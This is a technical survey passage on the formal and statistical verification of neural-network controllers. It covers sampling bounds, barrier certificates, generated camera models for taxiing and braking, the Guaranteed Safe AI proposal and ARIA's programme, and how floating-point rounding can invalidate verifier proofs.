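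The choice of what to calibrate also matters. Huang and colleagues' method, CDDR, predicts from the actual starting state using the actual commands. In a linear system with an accurate model, the remaining error is almost entirely noise, which affects the system in the same way whatever the controller does. They compared CDDR with two methods that calibrate on the states themselves, using a linear system with five state variables and a coverage guarantee of 95%.

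| Conditions after calibration | CDDR | Distance from the predicted set | Position of the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starting states at the corners of the initial set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| New feedback controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and extreme constant commands | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

CDDR's sets had about six times the volume of the others. Its coverage under changed conditions was also measured but not proved. Proving it would require a bound on the effect of the model's error for every allowed state and command, and the sets would have to grow by twice that bound. Huang and colleagues leave finding such a bound from data to future work. The noise must also keep the same distribution, so a worn actuator or a new sensor would require a new calibration.

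### Small missed probability, large missed distance

Coverage measures how often the system leaves a set, but not how far outside it goes. Suppose 99.95% of emergency stops end 5 to 6 metres from the obstacle, and in the other 0.05% glare blinds the camera and the vehicle hits the obstacle. The interval from 5 to 6 metres meets a 99.9% coverage guarantee, yet the collision is a reachable state 5 metres outside it.

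In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many samples are needed to recover the whole reachable set. They measure the error by *Hausdorff distance*, the largest distance from any point of one set to the nearest point of the other. An accuracy of r means every reachable state lies within r of the estimate, and every point of the estimate lies within r of a reachable state.

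They consider systems dx/dt = F(x) with n state variables, where F has Lipschitz constant L. Over a time T, such a system can stretch distances by a factor of up to e^{LT}. A region of radius r in the final set can therefore come from a region of radius only r/e^{LT} in the initial set. If the initial set has the volume of a ball of radius R, the smaller region occupies a share of roughly

(r/(e^{LT}·R))^n

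We have to draw about the reciprocal of this share to expect even one sample there. Liu and colleagues prove that no estimation method based on independent samples can avoid this cost in the worst case. If

N < (e^{LT}·R/r)^n · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^{n+1}

then for every method there is some system on which its error exceeds r with probability above δ. For four state variables, LT = 2, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.01, this gives

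e^8 × 10^4 × ln 50 / 32 ≈ 3.6 million samples

Halving r multiplies the number by 16. With 12 state variables, as in the quadrotor, the same formula gives about 10^19.

The corresponding upper bound is much higher, at about 230 billion samples for the four-variable example with uniform sampling. It guarantees only that no reachable state is further than r from the estimate. The estimate may still include states that the system cannot reach, depending on how the engineer constructs it from the samples.

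These results are consistent with the trial count of 4,603, which is enough to prove only a weaker claim. That test may miss any region with a small enough probability, while recovering the set requires finding every region of size r. The lower bound is also a worst case over a family of systems. Liu and colleagues suggest that using known structure, such as contraction or conservation of energy, could reduce the number of samples.

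The lower bound does not cover methods that choose each new sample based on earlier ones, so Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive method of this kind on simulated robot arms. Their fitted trends imply that, with random sampling, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples for four state variables and 65 times as many for eight. The adaptive method lowered these factors to about 7 and 23, which is still a steep rise with dimension.

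### From samples to every state

The Lipschitz argument that covers the gaps between samples in ReachNN also works for *barrier certificates*. For a system with random noise, a barrier certificate is a non-negative function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most 1 at every starting state.
- B is at least λ at every unsafe state.
- From every state, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

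The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most (1 + cH)/λ, because B would have to rise to λ while its average increases only slowly.

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, construct such a function from samples for a heated room. The temperature starts between 17 and 18 °C and must stay below 28 °C for three steps of five minutes. They draw 1,018,779 temperatures between 17 and 30 °C and simulate 4,445 next steps from each to average out the noise, which takes 4.5 billion simulated steps in total. They report that a solver then finds a quadratic B that meets every condition at every sampled temperature with a margin of 0.076. With λ = 18.7 and c = 0.29, the probability of overheating is at most (1 + 3 × 0.29)/18.7, or 10%.

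So far the conditions hold only at the samples. The problem has six unknowns, and the scenario formula shows with 99.5% confidence that at most a share ε = 0.0000139 of all temperatures fall short of the margin. Suppose the worst one falls short by v, and that the conditions change by at most L per degree. Then every temperature within v/L of it, on at least one side, also falls short. In a range w degrees wide, these temperatures make up a share of at least v/(Lw). This share cannot exceed ε, so

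v ≤ L·w·ε

If v is smaller than the margin, the conditions hold at every temperature.

The paper uses L = 2,160 and concludes that v is at most 0.03, but its formula leaves out the width w. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021), a longer treatment, includes it. With w = 13, the bound on v is 0.39, which exceeds the margin of 0.076, so the proof fails as published. This step can be repaired because L = 2,160 is much larger than necessary. The slope of the published B never exceeds 3.1 per degree, and the paper assumes that one step of the system does not magnify temperature differences. The conditions therefore change by at most about 6.2 per degree, which gives v ≤ 0.0011.

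The published coefficients also give B = 1.41 at 18 °C, although B must not exceed 1 at any starting temperature. Using 1.41 instead of 1 in the safety formula lowers the guaranteed probability of staying safe from 90% to 88%. The true probability is practically 100%, because the room warms by only about a quarter of a degree per step.

In n dimensions, the number of samples needed for uniform sampling grows with the nth power of L divided by the margin, similar to the growth Liu and colleagues found. According to Samari and colleagues, an engineer can also sample on a regular grid, as ReachNN does. For a system without noise, the result then needs no confidence level, but the number of grid points also grows exponentially with dimension.

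### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from the same data

The argument requires an upper bound on L, which is hard to obtain for an unknown system. The longer paper by Salamati and colleagues gives a formula, but it needs bounds on the system's equations and their derivatives. They suggest estimating L from data instead. The engineer computes the slope between many pairs of sampled states, records the largest slope in each of several batches, and estimates the largest possible slope by fitting a distribution to these maxima.

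Such an estimate can be too low. Suppose a braking controller commands full braking at every distance from 10 to 20 metres, except near 15.05 metres, where the command drops to zero and returns to full braking within 2 centimetres. The true Lipschitz constant is 100 per metre. An engineer who samples every 10 centimetres finds full braking at all 101 points, so every slope is zero and the estimate of L is zero. A surrogate that always brakes fully then appears to have no error anywhere, although its error at 15.05 metres is 1, the largest possible.

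An estimate based on samples will miss any spike that the samples miss. More samples make this less likely, but ruling it out requires a further assumption about the system.

The confidence level that Salamati and colleagues state accounts for the chance that the sampled states and noise are unrepresentative, but not for the chance that the estimate of L is too low. A certificate built on an estimated constant should therefore say that the system is safe with the given probability and confidence *if* its true Lipschitz constant is at most the value used. To remove this condition, the engineer needs a bound on L from another source, such as a network's weights or a physical limit on how fast the plant can respond.

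## Replacing the camera and the outside world with a model

An engineer can calculate how far a polynomial is from the network it replaces, because both have exact mathematical descriptions. A runway or a street has no such description. The engineer can verify the controller against a model that renders an image for every position of the vehicle, but no calculation can show that the model renders every image the real camera might take.

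### Joining a generated camera to a controller

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. A Cessna rolls down a runway at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. The software reduces each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, from which the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. The steering angle is

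φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

A verifier that treated the 128 pixels as inputs would mostly cover images that look nothing like a runway, because nobody can write a formula that picks out the ones that do. Katz and colleagues instead trained a generator to produce runway images from p, θ and two *latent variables*, numbers that stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They trained it as part of a *generative adversarial network*, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from training images and the generator learns to produce images that the second network misclassifies as training images. The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two form one joint network with four inputs instead of 128.

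The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator. Most network verifiers could not handle the best generator's architecture, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate it. The simulator, the generator and its smaller imitation therefore separate the verified network from a real camera, and none of the three has a proved error bound.

The analysis divides the values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a network verifier bounds the steering angle over all values of the latent variables, and the equations of motion then give the cells that the aircraft could enter next. For generated images, Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small region around the centre line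 within 16 seconds and stays there.

The word "never" depends on an unstated assumption. The training images show a 200-metre stretch of the runway, and the aircraft leaves that stretch within 40 seconds. The model has no variable for the distance along the runway, so the result covers later times only if the rest of the runway produces the same images.

The range of the latent variables also affects which images the proof covers. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with both variables between −1 and 1, but it often produced images with visible defects near the ends of this range. They therefore verified only the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which leaves out 36% of the possible combinations. Leaving out images can only make the proof easier. The omission is harmless if the camera never produces those images, but the proof cannot establish that.

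### Measuring the match to recorded images

Katz and colleagues judged the generator by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. They used Euclidean distance between pixel values, where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. The generator's *recall* is the share of training images within a chosen distance of an image it can produce. Using this measure, they found a faulty generator that seemed to render only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images with a dash in view.

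Recall covers only recorded images, which all came from the simulator and were also used to train the generator. New images may be further from what the generator can produce, so recall does not bound the error for a real camera.

Even for the recorded images, the distance is not zero, and the proof does not account for it. Suppose every real image were within a distance of 1 of a generated one, and the network's estimate of p could change by up to 2 metres per unit of distance. The estimate could then be wrong by up to 2 metres, and the steering angle by up to 0.74 × 2 ≈ 1.5 degrees. A sound proof would have to widen the range of steering angles in every cell by that amount. Katz and colleagues left combining generated images with pixel noise to future work.

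Pixel distance is also an indirect test, because a safety proof only requires every real image to produce a steering angle within the range computed for its cell. A wet runway might change every pixel without moving the angle out of that range, while a tyre mark that changes only a few pixels might push it far outside if the network mistakes the mark for the centre line. Engineers could check the steering angles on recorded images directly, but a finite set of recordings supports at most a statistical claim, like the conformal bounds in the previous section.

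### Composition and unrolling

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) keeps the model that generates the camera images and tightens the analysis. The earlier method computes one range of steering angles for a whole cell, so it does not record which angle goes with which position. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step.

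Cai and colleagues reduce the first loss by analysing the equations of motion together with the network (*composition*), so the verifier bounds the next state instead of the steering angle. They also combine two or three steps of the closed loop into one large network (*unrolling*), so they round up to whole cells less often. This is the symbolic reachability described earlier, applied to a network that includes a camera model.

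| Method | Taxiing: cells in the final region | Braking: cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 661 | 0 |
| Composition, one step | 383 | 0 |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 240 | 384 |
| Composition, three steps unrolled | Not attempted | 2,669 |

The braking column refers to the emergency brake with 10,000 cells. The one-step method could not prove safety even for an almost stationary vehicle 60 metres from the obstacle. In the slowest cells the speed is at most 0.3 metres per second, so a vehicle moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds. But a vehicle at the edge of its cell can cross into the next one, and the enclosure then has to include that whole cell. The enclosure therefore advances by a full cell, or 60 centimetres, at every step. This is at least 40 times as fast as the vehicle, and the enclosure reaches the obstacle in about 5 seconds.

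Running the controller less often reduces this drift because the vehicle moves further between roundings. When Cai and colleagues lowered the control rate from 20 to 5 times a second, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but the number of cells with a simulated crash rose by 4.4%. An engineer who relies on this result has to run the deployed controller at the lower rate too.

None of these improvements brings the generated images closer to real ones. A tighter analysis shrinks the enclosure towards the set of states that the aircraft can reach when the images are generated. If glare on a real runway sent the aircraft to a state outside the 240 cells but inside the 661, only the looser result would have included that state, and only by accident. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generated camera does not guarantee safety in the real world.

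The verifier's limits can also restrict which images the proof covers. In the braking model, four latent variables represent everything in the scene except the distance to the obstacle, and each varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. Cai and colleagues say that extensions such as wider ranges would need more scalable methods.

### Widening a model until it contains the recordings

Engineers can compare a model of a vehicle's motion with measurements more directly. A model is *reachset-conformant* with a set of recordings if, given the same starting state and commands, its reachable set contains every recorded state. *Conformance testing* checks a given model for this property, and a single recorded state outside the reachable set proves the model wrong. *Reachset-conformant identification* adds an uncertain term to the model and chooses the smallest range for that term that makes the reachable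 set contain every recorded state.

The emergency brake's speed equation with such a term w is

v_next = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u) + w

Under full braking (u = 1) and with w = 0, the speed falls by 0.3965 metres per second at each step. If the recorded drops range from 0.36 to 0.41, then w must range from −0.0135 to 0.0365. The weakest braking the widened model allows is 0.36/0.05 = 7.2 metres per second squared, so a stop from 30 metres per second takes at most about 63 metres.

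Suppose that on a wet road the speed falls by only 0.25 per step, so a stop takes about 91 metres. If the recordings include a wet road, identification raises the upper limit of w to 0.1465 and the model allows for the longer stop. If they do not, the model still conforms to every recording, and a verifier could prove that full braking from 70 metres away is safe, when in fact the vehicle would crash on a wet road.

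The engineer needs a further assumption to say anything about unrecorded behaviour. One possible assumption is that future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The range of w has two fitted ends, so by the scenario formula, 6,636 independent runs are enough to guarantee with 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of new runs stay within it. The engineer could instead assume a physical limit. If the brakes and tyres always achieve a deceleration of at least 3 metres per second squared, a stop takes at most about 151 metres. This bound holds in any weather, as long as the brakes and tyres achieve that deceleration, but it is more than twice the stopping distance in the recordings.

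Widening a surrogate to cover its error can be proved sufficient when the surrogate approximates another network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) analyses the taxiing aircraft with a controller that reacts continuously instead of once a second. In each cell, it replaces the joint network of generator and controller with a linear function plus an interval for the difference between the two. A network verifier can check that the interval is wide enough for every state, although some of these checks proved difficult for current tools.

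The linear function also has to be valid wherever the aircraft goes during the step, which may be outside the cell. But the engineer needs the linear function to compute where the aircraft goes. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore guess a region from simulated runs, enlarge it and compute the reachable set, then repeat with a larger region until the region contains the set. The finished model conforms to the generated camera, so it doesn't bound that camera's own error.

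### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing the safety of advanced AI on the same kind of argument. In its framework, a *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the taxiing example, the world model is the generator plus the equations of motion, and the specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway.

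The world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The set covers uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, as the intervals do in an interval MDP. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model would allow a class of behaviours, and the proof would have to hold for each one. They also require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate these effects.

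They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics |
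| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A generated camera is at level 1. Level 4 would amount to a containment guarantee for the physical world, but it would still need data. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even with perfect physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on the present state of human cells.

For errors in the world model, they give a simple rule. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

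(1 − ε)^n

This requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Otherwise, the union bound gives 1 − nε.

The proof does not give a value for ε. An hour of driving at 20 frames a second has 72,000 steps, and a 99% guarantee for that hour requires an ε of about 1.4 × 10^−7. Showing by testing alone that ε is that small, with 99% confidence, would take about 33 million independent trials without an error.

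Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Both measures reduce the number of steps over which errors can accumulate. However, a monitor helps only if the error shows up in the observations early enough for the backup to act, and the backup needs its own world model with weaker assumptions.

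### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that for the most serious AI threats nobody can build a sufficiently accurate model of the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain failures from bugs in the onboard software but had no proof about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

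The disagreement is sharpest over DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Dickson answers that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the required biology is far beyond current science.

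A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposal includes much narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Both versions appear in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. The narrow one is far easier to prove, because the machine can compare each order with a list and the proof needs no model of the human body. But it offers no protection against a dangerous sequence not on the list.

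Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the appropriate amount. They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs good predictions only along the path it takes, and an agent can correct its course, while a safety proof needs a model that includes every relevant outcome. An AI system's predictions might also be in a form that no human could audit.

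Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a regulator can challenge a stated assumption about tyre grip but not one hidden in training data. The stated assumption may still be false, though. Both sides can accept that a certificate holds only if the world model is right, but they dispute whether anyone can show that the model is right for the systems that matter most. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

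Dickson also asks how the recipient of a proof can know that it describes the machine in front of them. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a back door, and a user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the system at all. He concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

In 2024, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a research programme based on this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. The plan was to develop mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them and demonstrate the results in practical applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on the applications.

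ARIA stopped the AI training part in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for training went to the tools instead. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

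ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. The main focus is now cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. But the changes also move the work to systems whose world models can be much smaller. A program's source code is already a formal object, so a proof about it needs assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, but not about weather or human biology. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

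Physical systems remain a longer-term goal. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are developing languages in which people and AI systems can write world models that "soundly over approximate" many kinds of application. Such a language can express the claim that a model contains all real behaviour, but evidence for it has to come from measurements and physical knowledge. Ammann suggests that for scientific fields such as epidemiology and climate, verification may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

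Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people audit these and detect when observations no longer fit the model. Ammann lists Dickson's question about whether a proof describes the actual machine as an open problem.

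## Accounting for rounding in the verifier and in the deployed network

Dickson's question of whether a proof describes the machine in front of us arises even when the machine has no defects. A neural network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation, but most proofs concern the function the network would compute with exact real numbers. The verifier usually computes in floating point too. Rounding in either the verifier or the deployed network can therefore invalidate a certificate, and each needs its own correction.

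### One sum, two answers

Between 2^53 and 2^54, double precision can store only even numbers, so 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. Working from left to right, a computer gets

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

The exact value of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 1, whatever the order of addition. Suppose a neuron computes this sum, and the verifier adds from left to right in double precision with ordinary rounding. The verifier rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53 and reports a false upper bound of 0. Outward rounding fixes this by enclosing the partial sum in [2^53, 2^53 + 2] and the result in [0, 2], which contains the exact value.

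Now suppose the verifier subtracts before it adds 1. No step needs rounding, so even with outward rounding it reports [1, 1], which is correct for the real-valued function. But if the deployed network adds the 1 before subtracting, it outputs 0, which is outside the proved interval. A verifier using exact fractions would report the same incorrect interval for the deployed network.

Rounding can also remove a property that a proof relies on. Interval propagation bounds an increasing activation function by evaluating it only at the two ends of its input range. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), is increasing in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

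### False proofs about trained networks

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show that rounding can make a complete verifier produce false proofs. A complete verifier has no loose bounds that might happen to cover the rounding error. Jia and Rinard targeted MIPVerify, which translates a ReLU network into a mixed-integer program and checks whether any small change to an image can alter its classification.

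Jia and Rinard trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. The permitted changes to that image then included one that the exact network classified correctly, but by a margin smaller than the rounding error. Random changes of about 2 × 10^−7 to the pixels of this changed image were enough to make the real program misclassify it. The PyTorch library can compute a convolution in five ways that Jia and Rinard tested, each with its own pattern of rounding errors, so they searched for failures in each separately and found them in all five.

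The result shows that the verifier's proofs fail for some inputs to the deployed program. It does not measure how often an ordinary certified image is affected, because the test images were chosen at the very edge of what the verifier could prove.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, distinguishes two meanings of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact real-valued output. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce. A single input may have several such outputs, because parallel processors can finish their parts of a sum in a different order on each run.

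Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the network's order of operations at the network's precision. Suppose the verifier's intervals contain the two numbers the network is about to add. The network rounds their sum to a nearby number, while the verifier rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's result lies inside the new interval. The same argument applies to every later operation, through to the output.

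If the order is unknown, this argument fails at the first addition. Szász and colleagues prove that whenever an environment allows every order, the verifier's interval misses a possible output for some inputs and some choice of order. The miss can be large. If the verifier adds a hundred ones, then 2^53, then −2^53, it gets exactly 100, and its interval is [100, 100]. A network that starts with 2^53 loses each added 1 to rounding and outputs 0.

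Checking every order is impractical, since even ten numbers can be added in about 34 million ways. A verifier would need only two orders, the one that gives the smallest output for the lower bound and the one that gives the largest output for the upper bound. However, Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, do not always find the minimum. They suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method exists for all cases. Linear bound propagation does not avoid the problem, because for a sum of constants it reduces to interval arithmetic in one order.

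They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different environments. These networks classified 98.11% of digits correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One of them, run in PyTorch on a GPU, failed when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten. A practically sound verifier should not certify any images for such a network.

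| What changes the network's behaviour | Configurations that gave false proofs |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of summation, easiest test | 0 of 10 |
| Order of summation, harder test | 6 of 10 |
| Order of summation, hardest test | 10 of 10 |

None of the ten configurations was practically sound. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder test to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wide enough. The misbehaviour in the hardest test never appeared in the eight environments they tried, but the misbehaviour in the precision test did appear, and every configuration missed it. They propose no remedy and expect a practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the environment.

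### A bound for every order of summation

One way around the unknown order is to bound the total rounding error without following any order. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounded operation, which is 2^−53 in double precision. To compute the dot product w₁z₁ + … + w_n·z_n, the network rounds each product once and then performs n − 1 additions. Whatever the order, each product passes through at most n − 1 of them, so rounding multiplies it by at most n factors between 1 − u and 1 + u. Its contribution therefore changes by at most a share γ_n of its size, and

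|computed − exact| ≤ γ_n·(|w₁z₁| + … + |w_n·z_n|), where γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1

This assumes that no number overflows and omits a tiny extra term for results very close to zero. For small n·u, γ_n is about n·u. The table gives the bound when the absolute values of the products sum to 10. Its lengths are the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit and the number of colour values in a small photograph.

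| Format | u | Bound for n = 784 | Bound for n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10^−16 | 8.7 × 10^−13 | 3.4 × 10^−12 |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 0.00047 | 0.0018 |
| 16-bit | 0.00049 | 4.7 | 35 |

The error bound is proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values, so it can exceed the result when large terms cancel. In the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the absolute values add up to about 2^54. With two additions and no multiplications, the bound is about 2 × 2^−53 × 2^54 = 4. The interval 1 ± 4 is wide, but it contains the computed result for every order of summation.

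The bound covers different orders of the same products and additions. It does not automatically cover an algorithm that computes other products, such as the fast Winograd convolution that Jia and Rinard tested. The value of u must also match the hardware's rounding, so a bound for 32-bit arithmetic does not apply to hardware that rounds more coarsely.

### Adding a rounding term to a Lipschitz certificate

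Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds a complete certificate from this bound. The usual Lipschitz certificate compares the predicted class's score with each competitor's, and the difference is called the *margin*. If each margin exceeds L·R, where L is that margin's Lipschitz constant, no change to the input of Euclidean length up to R can alter the prediction.

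Murray keeps the real-valued network's constant L and bounds the rounding error separately, because a larger L would not cover rounding. Two almost identical inputs can round to outputs that differ by a fixed amount, so the ratio of output change to input change has no useful limit.

Let D_i bound the distance between the computed and exact outputs of layer i, and let A_i bound the length of the exact output. The *spectral norm* ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch a vector. For a ReLU layer with weights W_i and biases b_i, apart from the tiny term for results near zero,

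D_i = (‖W_i‖ + κ·‖|W_i|‖)·D_{i−1} + κ·‖|W_i|‖·A_{i−1} + u·‖b_i‖

Here |W_i| contains the absolute values of the weights, and κ is slightly larger than γ_n because adding the bias introduces one more rounding. The first term is the error inherited from earlier layers, and the other two are errors introduced at this layer. This is the earlier error recursion, starting from D_0 = 0 because the input is exact.

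Suppose a network has eight layers with 512 inputs each and no biases, and that ‖W‖ = 1, ‖|W|‖ = 10 and A = 10 at every layer. In 32-bit arithmetic, κ is about 0.00003. Each layer adds an error of about 0.003 and barely magnifies the error from earlier layers, so the total is at most about 0.024. In 16-bit arithmetic, κ is about 0.28, and each layer multiplies the error from earlier layers by 3.8. The bound after eight layers is about 480,000, which is far too large to use in a safety proof.

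These bounds fail if a number *overflows*, meaning that it exceeds the largest value the format can hold. Murray excludes this with two checks at each layer:

- No single product of a weight and an input can exceed the largest value.
- The sum of the absolute products, enlarged by the factor 1 + γ_n, plus the largest bias and a tiny allowance for results near zero, stays below the largest value.

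Both checks must hold for every input within distance R, and both use A_{i−1} + D_{i−1} as the largest possible length of the layer's input. Each layer's overflow check therefore depends on the error bound for the previous layer, and it must succeed before the recursion can continue.

The final condition, for each competing class, is

margin(x) − L·R − E_centre − E_ball > 0

The argument starts from the margin that the network computes at x. The exact margin at x can be smaller than this by up to E_centre. At another input, the exact margin can be smaller by up to a further L·R, and the margin the network computes there can be smaller still by up to E_ball. The recursion, together with a similar bound for the last layer, gives both rounding terms, E_centre and E_ball. These bounds hold for every order of summation, so the network may use different orders for the two inputs. Murray's machine-checked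 proof covers only sequential summation, but the dot-product bound it relies on is a standard result for any order.

### How many certificates survive

Murray first checked whether the usual certificate is loose enough to cover rounding errors it doesn't account for. In three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, a search found no false certificate for any test image at the standard radius, but it found false certificates for all three networks at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6.

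Murray altered the digit network so that large values in its last hidden layer cancel at the output. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the usual method still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, the search found a nearby image that the network classifies differently. A verifier that models only exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered network from the original. The new method rejected all the known false certificates and certified nothing for the altered network at the standard radius.

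The next table shows the share of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding bound | With rounding bound and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

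The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision before deployment. Murray measures how much the two runs differ at x and the actual size of the activations, then adds proved bounds for what the measurements do not cover. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points on handwritten characters, whose inputs are much smaller relative to R, so the loss on photographs is not due to the network's size.

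At 64 bits, accounting for rounding eliminated no certificates. At 16 bits, the method certified nothing on any network. For the photographs, n·u in the first layer is 1.5, and the program does not run. The 16-bit result assumes that every operation rounds to 16 bits. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, which should give a much smaller error. Murray leaves modelling these accelerators to future work.

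An existing tool, GPUPoly, also accounts for rounding in the deployed network, but its 32-bit version certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks tested. It adds an error for each product in its analysis, and these errors compound through the layers.

### The cost of outward rounding

Subtracting a rounding bound from the margin leaves the deployed network unchanged, but the verifier must still compute L and the bound safely. Outward rounding does this but can be slow. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers on nine small networks with a limit of five minutes each. PyRAT, which rounds outward on ordinary processors, decided only one case, largely because switching the processor's rounding mode is slow. Its GPU version cannot control rounding and gave two false proofs.

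Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outward on a GPU. It made no errors but timed out on seven of the nine cases. The timeouts may be partly because JET uses plain intervals, which give looser bounds than the methods in other tools.

Computing with ordinary rounding and then adding a proved bound on the error can be faster than computing in exact fractions. Murray did this for the spectral norms, which must not be underestimated. For the photograph network, Murray's method took 19.5 seconds, while an earlier certifier needed tens of hours to compute the norms in exact fractions.

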